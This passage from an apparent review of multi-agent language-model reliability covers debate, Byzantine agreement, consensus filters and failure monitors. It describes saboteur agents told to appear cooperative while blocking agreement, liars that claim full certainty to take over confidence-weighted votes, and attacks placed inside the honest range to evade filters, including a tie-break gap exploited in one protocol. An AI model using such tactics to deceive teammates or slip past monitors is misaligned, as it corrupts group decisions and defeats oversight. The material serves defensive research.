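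Some variety among the agents also helped. In a regression on 745 results, groups with no clear majority at the start ended about 8.5 points higher than otherwise similar groups. A second pass through the debate made no significant difference. Diversity gave modest gains when the team had strong members but didn't make up for a team of weak ones. Wu and colleagues report that larger teams did better, but they enlarged the team by adding the strongest available model, so that model's ability may have mattered more than the number of agents.

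Debate can improve a team that still isn't worth using. In Wynn and colleagues' most varied team, which had one agent from each of their three models, debate raised the MMLU score from 57.8% to 63.4%, but GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6%.

### Protecting an agent that is right but outnumbered

If debate does harm because agents abandon right answers, a rule that makes those answers harder to abandon should help. Choi and colleagues first tested an ideal version, in which an agent that gives the right answer keeps it for the rest of the debate. On their seven benchmarks, this raised Qwen's average after five rounds from 0.708 to 0.829, compared with 0.769 for the plain vote. Nobody can use this rule in practice, because it requires knowing the right answer, but the gain shows how much ordinary debates lose when agents abandon right answers.

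Their practical versions use the majority's answer as a stand-in for the truth. Under one rule, an agent keeps its answer if it matches the previous round's majority. Under the other, each agent has a 30% chance of adopting the majority's answer. After two rounds, both rules raised the average from 0.733 to about 0.763, still slightly below the result of a vote without debate. Such rules should limit the influence of a lone faulty agent, but they don't help a lone agent that is right, and the second rule pushes it towards the majority.

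*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a dissenting agent is right. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 debated 1,754 questions from six benchmarks for two rounds. They ended in a two-to-one split on 686 questions, and the dissenter was right on 175, or 25.5%. The majority vote scored 74.3% overall. A perfect rule for deciding when to side with the dissenter would have scored 84.3%, while always siding with the dissenter would have scored 19 points below the majority vote.

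Minority Sentinel makes this decision with a small statistical classifier trained on 22 features of the debate. They include how often agents endorsed each side's reasoning, whether the dissenter kept its position and whether it brought new arguments. Eight of the features are GPT-4o's assessments of the reasoning. The classifier overturned the majority only when it was confident, and these were the results:

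| Who decided whether to overturn the majority | Right to overturn | Wrong to overturn | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | +1.71 points |
| GPT-4o, reading the whole debate | 70 | 94 | −1.37 points |

GPT-4o rescued more correct dissenters but overruled even more correct majorities, so the group would have done better without it. He and colleagues attribute this to blind spots it shares with the debating models. GPT-4o may also have intervened too readily, since, unlike the classifier, it had no threshold tuned to avoid that.

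The gain of 1.71 points is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose a separate confidence threshold for each benchmark using the same questions on which they measured the gain, and some benchmarks had only a few dozen split votes. With a single threshold for all six benchmarks, the largest gain was 1.08 points. The benefit was concentrated in mathematics, where the classifier overturned 11 majorities and was right every time. This is presumably because a dissenter who corrects a calculation leaves clear evidence in the transcript. On common-sense questions, the classifier was right three times and wrong twice.

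He and colleagues didn't test the method with a deceptive agent, and a dissenter that is right can look like one that is lying, since both keep their position under pressure and offer new arguments. In six of the nine wrong decisions, the majority had been right and had argued reasonably, but the dissenter behaved like a correct one. A saboteur could learn to imitate that behaviour. Any rule that lets one agent overturn two others can also let a faulty agent win a vote it would otherwise have lost.

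## When the group must agree on one value

Voting works when one program collects the answers and announces the result. Agents that run on separate machines, or for separate owners, may have no such program. They may also have to make a choice that has no right answer, such as a meeting time, a file name or which of two plans to follow. The non-faulty agents then need to agree on the same value, even if a faulty one tells different agents different things.

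### The Byzantine generals

Pease, Shostak and Lamport, in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980), considered processors that have to synchronise their clocks. If all the processors work correctly, they can exchange readings and take an average. A faulty processor can prevent them from agreeing by reporting different times to different processors, which then compute different averages.

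Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, retold the problem as a story. Several generals surround a city and communicate only by messenger. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, and any of the generals, including the commander, may be a traitor. A solution has to meet two conditions:

- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sent.

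With three generals and one traitor, no method can guarantee both that loyal lieutenants act together and that they obey a loyal commander. Suppose the commander orders lieutenant A to attack, but lieutenant B tells A that the order was to retreat. If B is lying, A must obey the commander and attack. But the commander may be the traitor and may have sent the lieutenants different orders. A sees the same messages in both cases, so A must attack in both. By the same reasoning, a loyal B who received "retreat" must retreat. If the commander is the traitor, the two loyal lieutenants therefore do opposite things. According to Lamport's note on *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, people generally assumed before that paper that three processors could tolerate one fault.

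Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants passes on the order he received to the other two, then follows the majority of the three versions he has, or retreats if there is no majority. If one lieutenant is the traitor, each of the others still has two true copies of the order and only one false copy. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and hold the same three versions, so they make the same decision.

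In general, a group of n members can tolerate f faulty ones only if

n ≥ 3f + 1

so it needs four members for one fault, seven for two and ten for three. If a smaller group could manage, each of three generals could act out a third of its members, and three generals could then cope with one traitor after all. The general method takes f + 1 rounds of messages. Settling for approximate agreement, such as attack times within ten minutes of one another, doesn't lower the number of generals.

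Signatures lower the bound, because it depends on a traitor's ability to misreport what someone else said. Lamport and colleagues show that if nobody can forge or alter another general's message, the loyal generals can agree no matter how many traitors there are. A chat log that every agent reads also helps, since a liar can't tell two members different things. The bound therefore matters most for agents that exchange private, unsigned messages.

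A group that must agree on one value has to meet three requirements. Agreement means the non-faulty members all hold the same value. Validity means the value is legitimate, for instance because a non-faulty member proposed it. Liveness means the group eventually finishes. A group that always chose zero would satisfy agreement and liveness, but it might violate validity because no member may have proposed zero. If the group instead waited until every member was satisfied, it would never adopt an illegitimate value, but a single saboteur could prevent it from ever finishing.

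### Groups that never finished

The generals' theorem assumes that loyal members follow the algorithm exactly. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested what language model agents do without one. Each honest agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50 and has no reason to prefer it. In every round, each agent proposes a number with a short public justification, reads the other proposals and votes to stop or continue. The game ends when two thirds of all the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The outcome is valid if all the honest agents then hold the same number and at least one of them started with it.

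With no faulty agent, a simple program could reach agreement in one round by having every agent adopt the lowest number on the list. The language model agents reached valid agreement in only 41.6% of 600 runs without a faulty agent. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. The success rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen.

Agents agreed less often when their prompt said saboteurs might be present, even though there were none. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 59.1% of runs with that prompt and in 75.4% with one that said everyone was honest, and it took about twice as long with the first. Part of the gap may come from the reassurance rather than the warning. In Becker and colleagues' debates, by contrast, a warning about unreliable information usually raised accuracy. Those agents could compare a doubtful passage with what they knew, whereas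 agents in the number game have nothing to check a proposal against.

Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four saboteurs to eight honest Qwen3-14B agents, with 25 runs for each number of saboteurs. The saboteurs were told to prevent agreement while appearing cooperative. Just one was enough to make valid agreement collapse. Almost all the failures were timeouts, and the groups rarely settled on an illegitimate number. Twenty-five runs are enough to detect a collapse but not small differences, since an observed rate of 50% would be compatible with a true rate from about 32% to 68%.

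These saboteurs were weaker than the traitors in the generals' problem, because they had to send everyone the same message and couldn't block anyone else's. A lone saboteur's vote couldn't stop the game from ending, because a group of nine needed only six votes and had eight honest agents. The saboteur must instead have kept the honest agents from choosing the same value, or from recognising that they had.

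The instructions may have helped the saboteur. The prompt that warned of saboteurs said that "ALL agents must propose the SAME value" for the honest agents to win, although a later line required this only of the honest agents. An agent that took the earlier line literally would keep waiting for the saboteur to propose the same value.

A group that fails to agree in time does less hidden damage than one that agrees on an illegitimate value. The user can see the timeout and fall back on a default, but agreement on an illegitimate value looks like success.

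Newer models reach agreement more readily, at least when every member is honest. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026) placed 36 agents in a network and had them try to all choose the same colour, red or blue. Each agent earned 20 pence if the network agreed on its preferred colour, 15 pence if the network agreed on the other colour, and nothing if there was no agreement. Six older open models, from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral families, agreed in 165 of 2,160 games. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed in 129 of 180, but it was tested under a narrower set of conditions.

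GPT-5.6 Sol did well mainly because its agents gave up their own preference when most of their neighbours disagreed. It is unclear whether this would help against a saboteur, because none of the games had one. The ability to reach agreement also varied between models in *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026), where agents had to settle competing claims to a goal. Five of the seven models agreed on more than 90% of conflicts in the first round, but two Llama models agreed on only 70.7% and 60.6%.

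### Six faulty members out of seven

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports an apparently opposite result. Groups of seven agents reached correct answers with six faulty members, although the classical bound allows only two. The method gives more weight to more confident agents.

The prompt-level probe has each agent give a number between 0 and 1 with its answer. The hidden-state probe uses the model's activations, the numbers that pass through its network as it writes. It averages one layer's activations over the whole answer, compresses them from about 4,096 numbers to 256, and feeds them to a logistic regression, a simple classifier trained on answers known to be right or wrong. On test questions, the best probes correctly classified 84% to 85% of mathematics answers and 93% to 95% of answers about safety.

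Each agent then adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. After that, the group chooses the answer with the highest average confidence among its supporters, using the number of supporters only to break ties. If one sound agent answers 35 with a confidence of 0.9 and six faulty agents answer 40 with a confidence of 0.6, the group answers 35.

The results depended heavily on the network and on the kind of probe. These are the shares of individual agents that were right before and after the procedure, with six faulty members out of seven:

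| Network | Stated confidence, mathematics | Stated confidence, safety | Hidden-state probe, both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 70% → 90% | 26% → 30% | 14% → 100% |
| Star, sound agent at the centre | 61% → 100% | 21% → 43% | 14% → 100% |
| Chain | 70% → 81% | 31% → 31% | 14% → 43% |
| Star, faulty agent at the centre | 67% → 69% | 17% → 4% | 14% → 29% |

The "malicious" agents in these tests were weaker models given the same prompts as the honest agent, and they weren't trying to deceive anyone. GPT-3.5-turbo played the malicious agents when GPT-4o-mini was the honest one, and Llama 3 did when Llama 3.1 was. Many of their answers were right. On mathematics in the complete graph, 70% of all first answers were correct. Only one of the seven agents was honest, so even if it was always right, the other six must have been right at least 65% of the time.

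In the hidden-state tests the weak models were wrong far more often, partly because Zheng and colleagues chose the ten questions for each task to create a clear gap between the strong and weak models. The starting accuracy of 14% is about one in seven, as it would be if the strong model were always right and the weak one always wrong. With only ten questions, each one changes the group's score by 10 points.

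Both tasks had answers that an agent could judge for itself. A model that makes an arithmetic mistake may be less sure of the result, so its confidence can help show who is right. In Berdoz and colleagues' game, no number is more correct than another, so confidence can't help in this way. Zheng and colleagues' results don't contradict the generals' theorem, because the theorem covers that harder case and allows traitors to do anything.

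A faulty centre also isolated the other agents. With the hidden-state probe, only two of the seven agents in the star ended with the right answer, presumably the honest one and the centre, which had copied it. The other five could read only the centre and apparently saw its original answer. A final count over all seven agents still gave the right answer to all ten questions, but someone outside the network must collect every agent's confidence to do this. With stated confidence on the safety questions, the final count was right on only two of the ten.

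### A liar who claims certainty

An agent can mislead the group by stating a confidence of 1.0. Suppose six honest agents answer 35 with a confidence of 0.9 and one dishonest agent answers 40 with a confidence of 1.0. Every agent that reads the dishonest agent's message adopts 40. Even if they didn't, 40 would win the final count because its average confidence is higher. Adding more honest agents wouldn't help unless they also claimed complete certainty. A plain majority vote would choose 35 by six to one.

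Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tried this attack on groups with four strong agents, two weak ones and one liar. On 30 commonsense questions, with GPT-5 as the strong model and GPT-4o as the weak one, confidence weighting lowered the strong agents' accuracy from 85% to 17% in a complete graph and from 83% to 39% in a sparser network. Zheng and colleagues had found the complete graph to be among the best networks because every agent could hear the honest one directly, but it also lets every agent hear a liar directly.

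An agent can't fool the hidden-state probe just by writing a false number. But the defender must be able to read every member's activations, and the owner of a hostile agent has no reason to allow that. The probe was also trained on models trying to answer correctly, and Zheng and colleagues didn't test it on one that was lying.

### Discarding the extremes

In classical methods for agreeing on a number, each member sorts the values it has received, discards the f lowest and the f highest, and uses the rest, regardless of how confident anyone is. Suppose four honest agents hold 20, 22, 24 and 26, and a faulty one sends 50. The plain average is 28.4, which is higher than any honest value. With f = 1, the agent holding 22 discards 20 and 50 and averages 22, 24 and 26, which gives 24.

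The filter always keeps the result within the range of the honest values. A faulty value above every honest one is among the f highest, so the agent discards it. The agent likewise discards a faulty value below every honest one. A faulty value inside the range can survive, but it can move the result only a little. If the fifth agent had sent 21, the average after filtering would have been 22.3.

The filter also limits the damage when a faulty agent sends different values to different members. If the agent sends 50 to one honest agent and 0 to another, they get 24 and 22, and no other value it sends can produce a result outside that range. The honest agents began up to 6 apart and are now at most 2 apart, and further rounds bring them closer. But the filter meets a weaker form of validity than Berdoz and colleagues required, since 22.3 lies within the honest range but is nobody's original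 proposal.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, put this filter in front of language model agents. The software removed the extremes, and the agent, running on Llama-3.2-3B, chose its next whole number after reading what was left. There were fifteen honest agents in a complete graph and a varying number of saboteurs, half of which tried to pull the group up and half down. These results come from ten trials per setting:

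| Saboteurs | Agreement without the filter | Agreement with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | not used |
| 2 | 10% | 100% |
| 4 | 30% | 100% |

The rise from 10% to 30% is probably noise in such a small sample. More time didn't help the unfiltered groups. With six saboteurs, none of the ten trials succeeded, whether the game lasted 10, 20 or 30 rounds. By the classical bound, fifteen honest agents should be able to tolerate up to seven saboteurs. But the bound means only that a suitable algorithm exists, and an agent told to move towards the others isn't following such an algorithm.

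A defender rarely knows how many members are faulty. Anand and Pappas therefore set the filter to discard the six highest and six lowest values, and tested it on groups with zero, two or four saboteurs. Every trial succeeded, including those with no saboteur, where unfiltered groups agreed only 60% of the time. Discarding honest values did no harm because the remaining values were close together. Trimming may also have made the agents' task easier by giving them fewer conflicting numbers.

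The test favoured the filter, though. The saboteurs were told to propose values near 0 or 50, which the filter removes, and they didn't know it was there. This may be why it kept working with more saboteurs than the theory allows. Anand and Pappas note that an adversary could evade the filter by proposing numbers within the range of the honest agents' values. They counted any shared final number as a success, so their success rates aren't comparable with those of Berdoz and colleagues.

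### Why the filter doesn't carry over to text

Plans and explanations can't be ranked from lowest to highest the way numbers can. Two agents can describe the same plan in entirely different words, while a saboteur can copy an honest plan and change one step. Software can turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and discard the texts that lie far from the rest. This works only if harmful texts lie further from the rest than honest ones do.

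In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) found that a filter based on the distance between text embeddings often failed to separate honest texts from attacks. Agents judged scientific claims and explained their verdicts, and the attackers gave the same verdict as the honest majority but corrupted the reasoning. Measured as an angle from the centre of the honest texts, half of the honest texts were more than 30 degrees away and a tenth were more than 57 degrees away, while the typical attack was between 33 and 49 degrees away. The filter's limit of 37 degrees therefore excluded some honest texts, yet it let in 90% of the attacks designed to evade it.

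At a 5% false alarm rate, a simple measure of how closely a text's vocabulary matched the others caught 38% to 80% of the attacks, while an embedding model caught at most 8%. Tightening the output format helped more, making the honest texts about twenty times more alike without bringing the attacks any closer to them. A group that has to agree on a plan may therefore do better to agree on a few fixed fields, such as the tool, the file and the deadline, than on a paragraph.

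Even with fixed fields, a small gap in the rules can undo a formal guarantee. Xu and colleagues found one in their own protocol. Eight honest agents split five to three in favour of "insufficient evidence", and two saboteurs voted with the minority, creating a five-five tie. The published tie-breaking order favoured the minority's verdict, so the protocol issued a valid certificate for it. The saboteurs needed only to read the rules to exploit this gap. A four-line change fixed it, and the protocol no longer certifies ties.

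### Letting each receiver judge

Lee and colleagues filter answers by judged quality instead of distance. In their method, Self-Anchored Consensus, each agent first answers the question and scores its own answer between 0 and 1. In every round it then scores its neighbours' answers, ignoring any confidence they claim, so a faulty agent can't gain influence by claiming to be certain. The agent discards up to F of the lowest-scoring answers, but only those that score below its own, and revises its answer after reading the rest.

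The table compares the strong agents' accuracy in complete graphs before and after six rounds. The first three groups had one liar and two weak agents, and the last had three liars and no weak agents.

| Questions | Strong model | Confidence weighting | Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 problems from MATH | GPT-4o-mini | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 68% → 47% | 68% → 72% |
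| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT-25 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

The method prevented the collapse, but the liars were easy to catch because each one replayed a weak model's answer to a different question. An agent that solved the problem itself would usually see that the answer didn't fit. A plausible wrong answer would be a harder test. In Gong and colleagues' study, for example, receivers often gave up correct answers after reading a well-argued draft. Lee and colleagues also point out that an overconfident agent can score its neighbours' correct answers too low, discard them and stay wrong.

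A plain vote would have done better on the last set of questions. All four GPT-5.6 Sol agents began with the right answer to every problem, so they would have outvoted the three liars every time. After six rounds of scoring and revising, they were right 93% of the time. The method also needs 13 model calls per agent, or 91 for a group of seven, compared with seven calls for a single vote. It makes more sense where agents can receive messages from only some of the others and the whole group can't vote.

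In such a network, discarding messages can cut the group in two. Suppose there are two teams of four, with every agent linked to its teammates but only one link between the teams. If the agents at either end of that link each discard one neighbour, they may discard each other, and the teams can then hold different answers indefinitely. Lee and colleagues rule this out by requiring the network to be (F + 1)-robust. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of its members, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside that group. The two-team network is only 1-robust, so it fails this requirement even for F = 1. A fully connected network of seven agents is 4-robust, so it meets the requirement for F = 3.

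In a robust network, some agent's information can still reach all the others after every agent has discarded F neighbours, but the information may be wrong and the agents may not agree. Anand and Pappas used a related condition for the numerical filter, and tested the filter on a densely connected network that met the condition for up to four saboteurs. Agents on that network already agreed most of the time without the filter, so it added little.

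Sparse links between tight groups can prevent agreement even when no agent is faulty. In one of Jones and colleagues' networks, nine groups of four formed a ring with few links between neighbouring groups. Without messages, GPT-5.6 Sol agents agreed in none of 30 games on this ring, compared with 28 of 30 on a network with well-connected hubs. When the agents could message their neighbours, they agreed in 18 games on the ring and all 30 on the network with hubs.

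## Uncertainty and disagreement as early warnings

Voting and agreement rules limit how much a faulty agent can affect the result, but they don't signal when a run is going wrong. A monitor is a program or model that tracks a run and estimates whether it will fail. Many monitors check for uncertainty within each agent or disagreement between agents.

### What a warning has to do

A warning is useful only if it comes while the team can still avoid the damage. The monitor that raises it must work without access to the right answer, since if the answer were available, the team could use it directly. The monitor must also distinguish runs that are going wrong from tasks that are merely hard, because restarting a hard task doesn't make it easier.

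A high AUROC, the usual score for a monitor, doesn't show that the monitor can tell a failed attempt from a successful attempt at the same task. AUROC is the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, so a perfect monitor scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, give the example of two programming tasks that one agent attempted ten times each. It solved the first task nine times and the second only once. A monitor that ignores the runs and uses each task's failure rate as the risk score for every attempt at it has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs, even though it gives failed and successful attempts at the same task the same score.

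On one large benchmark with repeated attempts at each task, a predictor that knew only how hard each task was scored 0.945 overall, but exactly 0.5 when comparing runs of the same task. Real monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55 on that same-task comparison early in a run. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues calculate that stopping runs early saves computation only once the same-task score reaches about 0.84 to 0.93. The monitors' scores improved later in the run and were higher for weaker agents. Knowing that a task is hard is still useful, for example for assigning a better model, but it doesn't justify stopping a particular run. All of this evidence comes from single agents, mostly writing code.

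### Reading doubt from token probabilities

*Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Barbi, Yoran and Geva, 2025) presents a monitor that tracks each agent's choices and restarts the team's conversation when an agent seems too unsure. The paper uses "rogue" to mean confused rather than malicious.

The main test is a detective game. In the asymmetric version, an agent called Accuser knows what the culprit looks like but can't see the suspects. Another agent, Intel, sees all ten suspects but doesn't know which is the culprit. Accuser asks questions about the suspects and can end the game at any time by accusing one of them. If it makes no accusation within 31 turns, the team loses. In the symmetric version there are 20 suspects, every agent sees all of them, and each agent holds a few facts about the culprit that it can share.

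A language model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Most tokens reveal little about the decision, so Barbi and colleagues used only the positions where an agent wrote a suspect's number, in its reasoning or its action. They took the ten most probable tokens at each position, because closed models don't reveal the full list, and calculated three statistics. If pᵢ is the probability of option i, its surprise is −log₂ pᵢ, and

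entropy H = Σ pᵢ × (−log₂ pᵢ)

varentropy V = Σ pᵢ × (−log₂ pᵢ − H)²

kurtosis K = Σ pᵢ × (−log₂ pᵢ − H)⁴ ÷ V²

Entropy is the average surprise, and it is low when one option dominates. Varentropy is the variance of the surprise. (The paper prints a minus sign in front of it, evidently a slip, since a variance can't be negative.) Kurtosis is high when rare options account for most of that variance. With three suspects, the statistics look like this:

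| Probabilities | Entropy (bits) | Varentropy | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.86 | 48 |
| 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.92 | 1.44 | 3.25 |
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.50 | 0.25 | 1 |

Entropy rises as the agent's uncertainty grows, but varentropy rises and then falls. High varentropy can therefore mean that the agent has one likely option and one or two unlikely ones.

For each turn, the monitor records the highest value of each statistic and the turn number. A ridge classifier, a regression that penalises large weights, uses some combination of these to estimate the probability that the team will win. Barbi and colleagues trained it on 210 games, labelled only by whether the team won. They used another 90 games to choose the statistics, the shape of the curve and the alarm threshold, then tested the result on 180 more. The best choices differed by model and role. For the Accuser,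 the monitor worked best with varentropy on Qwen and entropy on GPT-4o, and thresholds in the asymmetric game ranged from 0.36 to 0.55. When the estimate fell below the threshold, the software wiped the conversation and the team restarted the same game.

### What the resets achieved

These are the shares of asymmetric games won, averaged over three or four repetitions, with at most one reset per agent. The random alarms came from a monitor that fired with a fixed probability, regardless of what the agents did.

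| Model | No monitor | Random alarms | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 59.8% | 62.5% | 70.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 53.6% | 54.7% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4o | 62.0% | 62.6% | 68.3% |

A second reset raised the average gain from 9.0 points to 11.8. Llama had the largest gain, 17.4 points, with two resets and 14 suspects, using a monitor trained on games with ten suspects. In the symmetric game, the gains were between 4.1 and 7.0 points, and a second reset added nothing. Random alarms also did better in that game, and with Qwen they achieved more than half of the monitor's gain. The extra attempts made the asymmetric games 1.6 times as long with one reset and 1.9 times as long with two.

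The monitor must have detected more than difficulty, because replaying a hard game doesn't make it easier. But it may have mostly detected that a team was running out of turns. Without a monitor, Qwen's teams made an accusation in 77% of games, and 78% of those accusations were right. With two resets, they made an accusation in 94% of games, and 77% were right. The whole gain came from teams that would otherwise have run out of turns. A simple rule that restarted any long game might have done nearly as well, but Barbi and colleagues report no monitor that used the turn number alone. With GPT-4o, nearly every game already ended in an accusation, so its smaller gain came from more accurate accusations.

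The second environment, GovSim, is a simulated fishery. The agents decide how much to catch, then discuss their plans, and the remaining stock doubles each round up to its original size. The community survives if the fish last 12 rounds. Nobody can put caught fish back, so a reset only repeats the latest discussion, and the agents don't remember the first attempt. With Qwen-1.5-110B, the monitor raised the survival rate from 35% (7 of 20 games) to 55% (11 of 20). The 95% intervals are ±20.1 and ±21.8 points, so the extra four games could easily be luck. GPT-4o's communities always survived, but the share of the sustainable catch they took rose from 69.1% ± 6.6 to 76.0% ± 4.8 with the monitor.

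The intervention worked much better when it restarted the shared conversation. Qwen's teams won 70.1% of asymmetric games with a full reset, 59.8% with no intervention, and 56.6% when the software had only the flagged agent redo its step. The drop from 59.8% to 56.6% is within the noise, but there is no sign that redoing the step helped, probably because the false statement was still in the conversation when the agent tried again. The agent that hesitates may also be the one that read the error rather than the one that made it.

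Barbi and colleagues reviewed 50 alarms from Llama's games. In 24, an agent had shared false information, in 8 it kept asking about the same suspect, in 4 it had lost its role, and in 2 it had forgotten something it had read. The other 12 alarms, or 24%, had no visible cause. The review didn't include turns without an alarm, so it doesn't show how often the same problems occurred unnoticed. In 20% of games, the team lost without an alarm. Alarms in games that the team went on to win tended to come early, which is a problem because early alarms could save the most work.

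### Disagreement before the discussion

Entropy can also measure how divided a group is, if pᵢ is the share of agents that gave answer i. When five agents split three, one and one, the entropy is

0.6 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 1.37 bits

The Shannon entropy of the agents' answers measures how much they disagree. For five agents, it is 0 bits if they all agree and 2.32 bits if they all give different answers. Calculating it requires no token probabilities, training or knowledge of the right answer. But if three agents agree and the other two differ from them and from each other, the entropy is 1.37 bits whether the three are right or wrong, and it doesn't show which agent is at fault.

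*The Value of Variance* (2026) found that debates that ended in a wrong answer tended to have more changes of mind by individual agents, more disagreement between agents and higher entropy in the group's output. In *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates*, Bilgin, Sami and Licato (2026) end a debate once entropy falls below a threshold. They found this an efficient alternative to majority voting, especially with many agents and multiple-choice questions. Low entropy shows that further rounds are unlikely to change the answer, but the answer may still be wrong, because debating agents often agree unanimously on a wrong one.

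A monitor should therefore measure disagreement before the agents talk to one another. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven models from seven companies, including Claude Haiku and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judge whether programs were correct. The models voted separately, then saw one another's verdicts and reasons and voted again. On the 291 programs for which every judge gave a readable verdict in every round, the share of unanimous votes rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one exchange. Accuracy barely changed, with the majority wrong on 24 programs before the discussion and 22 after three rounds. But 16 of the 24 wrong votes before the discussion were split, while all 22 afterward were unanimous.

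Still, the count of 16 in 24 makes a split vote look like a stronger warning than it was, because about 176 of the 291 first votes were split. The majority was wrong in 9% of the split votes and 7% of the unanimous ones. An alarm at every split would have been false about 160 times. Close splits were more informative. Across all 600 programs, four-to-three majorities were right 65.3% of the time and larger majorities 85.5%. An alarm for four-to-three votes alone would have sounded 98 times and caught about 34 of the panel's 107 or so errors. Entropy can be used to pick out these votes, since it is 0.99 bits for a four-to-three split and 0.59 bits for a six-to-one split.

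Disagreement can disappear when agents simply reconsider their answers. When Shu asked the judges to take a second look without showing them any other verdicts, the share of unanimous panels rose from 43.2% to 83.6% on the programs used for this comparison. At least 71% of the split panels became unanimous. Shu's judges had only two verdicts to choose from and ran with randomness switched off, so other groups may keep more of their disagreement. It is still safer to save each agent's first answer.

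Initial disagreement is also less useful when the agents are alike. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) studies systems that sort cases by urgency and call a human when agents disagree. It describes a "correlated agreement blindness" in which similar agents make the same mistake, so no human is called. It argues that the problem will grow as models become more capable and their training converges.

### Confidence in newer agents

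An agent can also say how confident it is. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested stated confidence and several token-probability measures on five open models, from Qwen3.5-27B to Kimi K2.6. The agents searched the web to answer difficult research questions and gave a confidence from 0 to 100 at every step. At the end of a run, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85, higher than any token-probability measure. Halfway through a run, no measure exceeded 0.60. These scores pool different questions, so part of the 0.85 may reflect differences in question difficulty.

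An alarm that flagged every run with confidence below 90 at the halfway point would have been almost useless. It would have caught 96% of the failures, but only 64% of the runs it flagged went on to fail, barely above the failure rate of about 62% across all runs. At the end of the run, the same threshold caught 76% of failures, and 88% of the runs it flagged had failed.

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to agents changing direction. On one benchmark, the agent abandoned its line of search at least once in 87% of runs, so doubts about the old line had little bearing on the final answer. On command-line tasks, where earlier commands change files and limit what the agent can do next, stated confidence already had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through.

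A warning at the end of a single agent's run comes too late to save that run, though restarting then still worked better than intervening midway. In a team, one agent often picks up where another finishes, so a confidence check at the handover could still protect the rest of the team. Li and colleagues didn't test teams, however.

Stated confidence was much less reliable in the experiments of Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, which also reviews 120 papers. They had agents forecast at every step whether the run would succeed, and compared the forecasts with a baseline that used only the number of steps so far. The first task was a simulated household in which the agent had up to 50 steps to find and move objects:

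| Model | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of the step count |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 | 0.77 |

Llama tended to be more confident in the runs that failed, so a monitor that relied on its confidence would have done worse than chance. The step count predicted failure well, largely because successful runs finished early and failing ones continued to the limit. On short research questions, by contrast, Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence separated good runs from bad ones better than the step count did. The step count was no better than chance there because most runs had about the same length.

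Gemini's forecasts still exceeded the actual success rate by about 25 percentage points early in the run and 61 points late, although the late figure rests on only 13 forecasts. The models were overconfident late in the run in all four combinations of model and task. Averaging over the whole run can hide this. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, was 17 points too pessimistic at the first step and 32 points too optimistic at the sixth, so the errors partly cancelled. Anyone who relies on stated confidence should check it separately for early and late steps, on the same model and task, and compare it with a simple count of steps.

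### Combining the scores of several agents

A monitor for a whole workflow has to combine many scores into one. The obvious method, multiplying them, assumes that errors are independent, as the chain calculation does. Lin and colleagues use a coin toss to show that the product can be too low or too high even when every score is accurate. If two steps depend on the same toss, each has a 50% chance of success and the product is 25%. But the run succeeds half the time if both steps need heads, and never if one needs heads and the other needs tails.

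In the household task, multiplying Qwen3.5-9B's success rates for each step predicted that 49% of runs would reach step 20 without a wrong move. This was too low. The true figure was 62%, because mistakes tended to cluster in the same runs. Multiplying the agents' stated confidence has the opposite problem if they are slightly overconfident at every step, because the product becomes increasingly too high compared with the true rates. On chains of four independent questions, overconfidence had a larger effect than clustering.

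Other methods allow for recovery. One that Lin and colleagues review treats a run as moving between states until it succeeds or fails permanently. If at each step a working agent has a 10% chance of finishing correctly and a 5% chance of failing irreversibly, its chance of eventually succeeding is 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.05), or about 67%.

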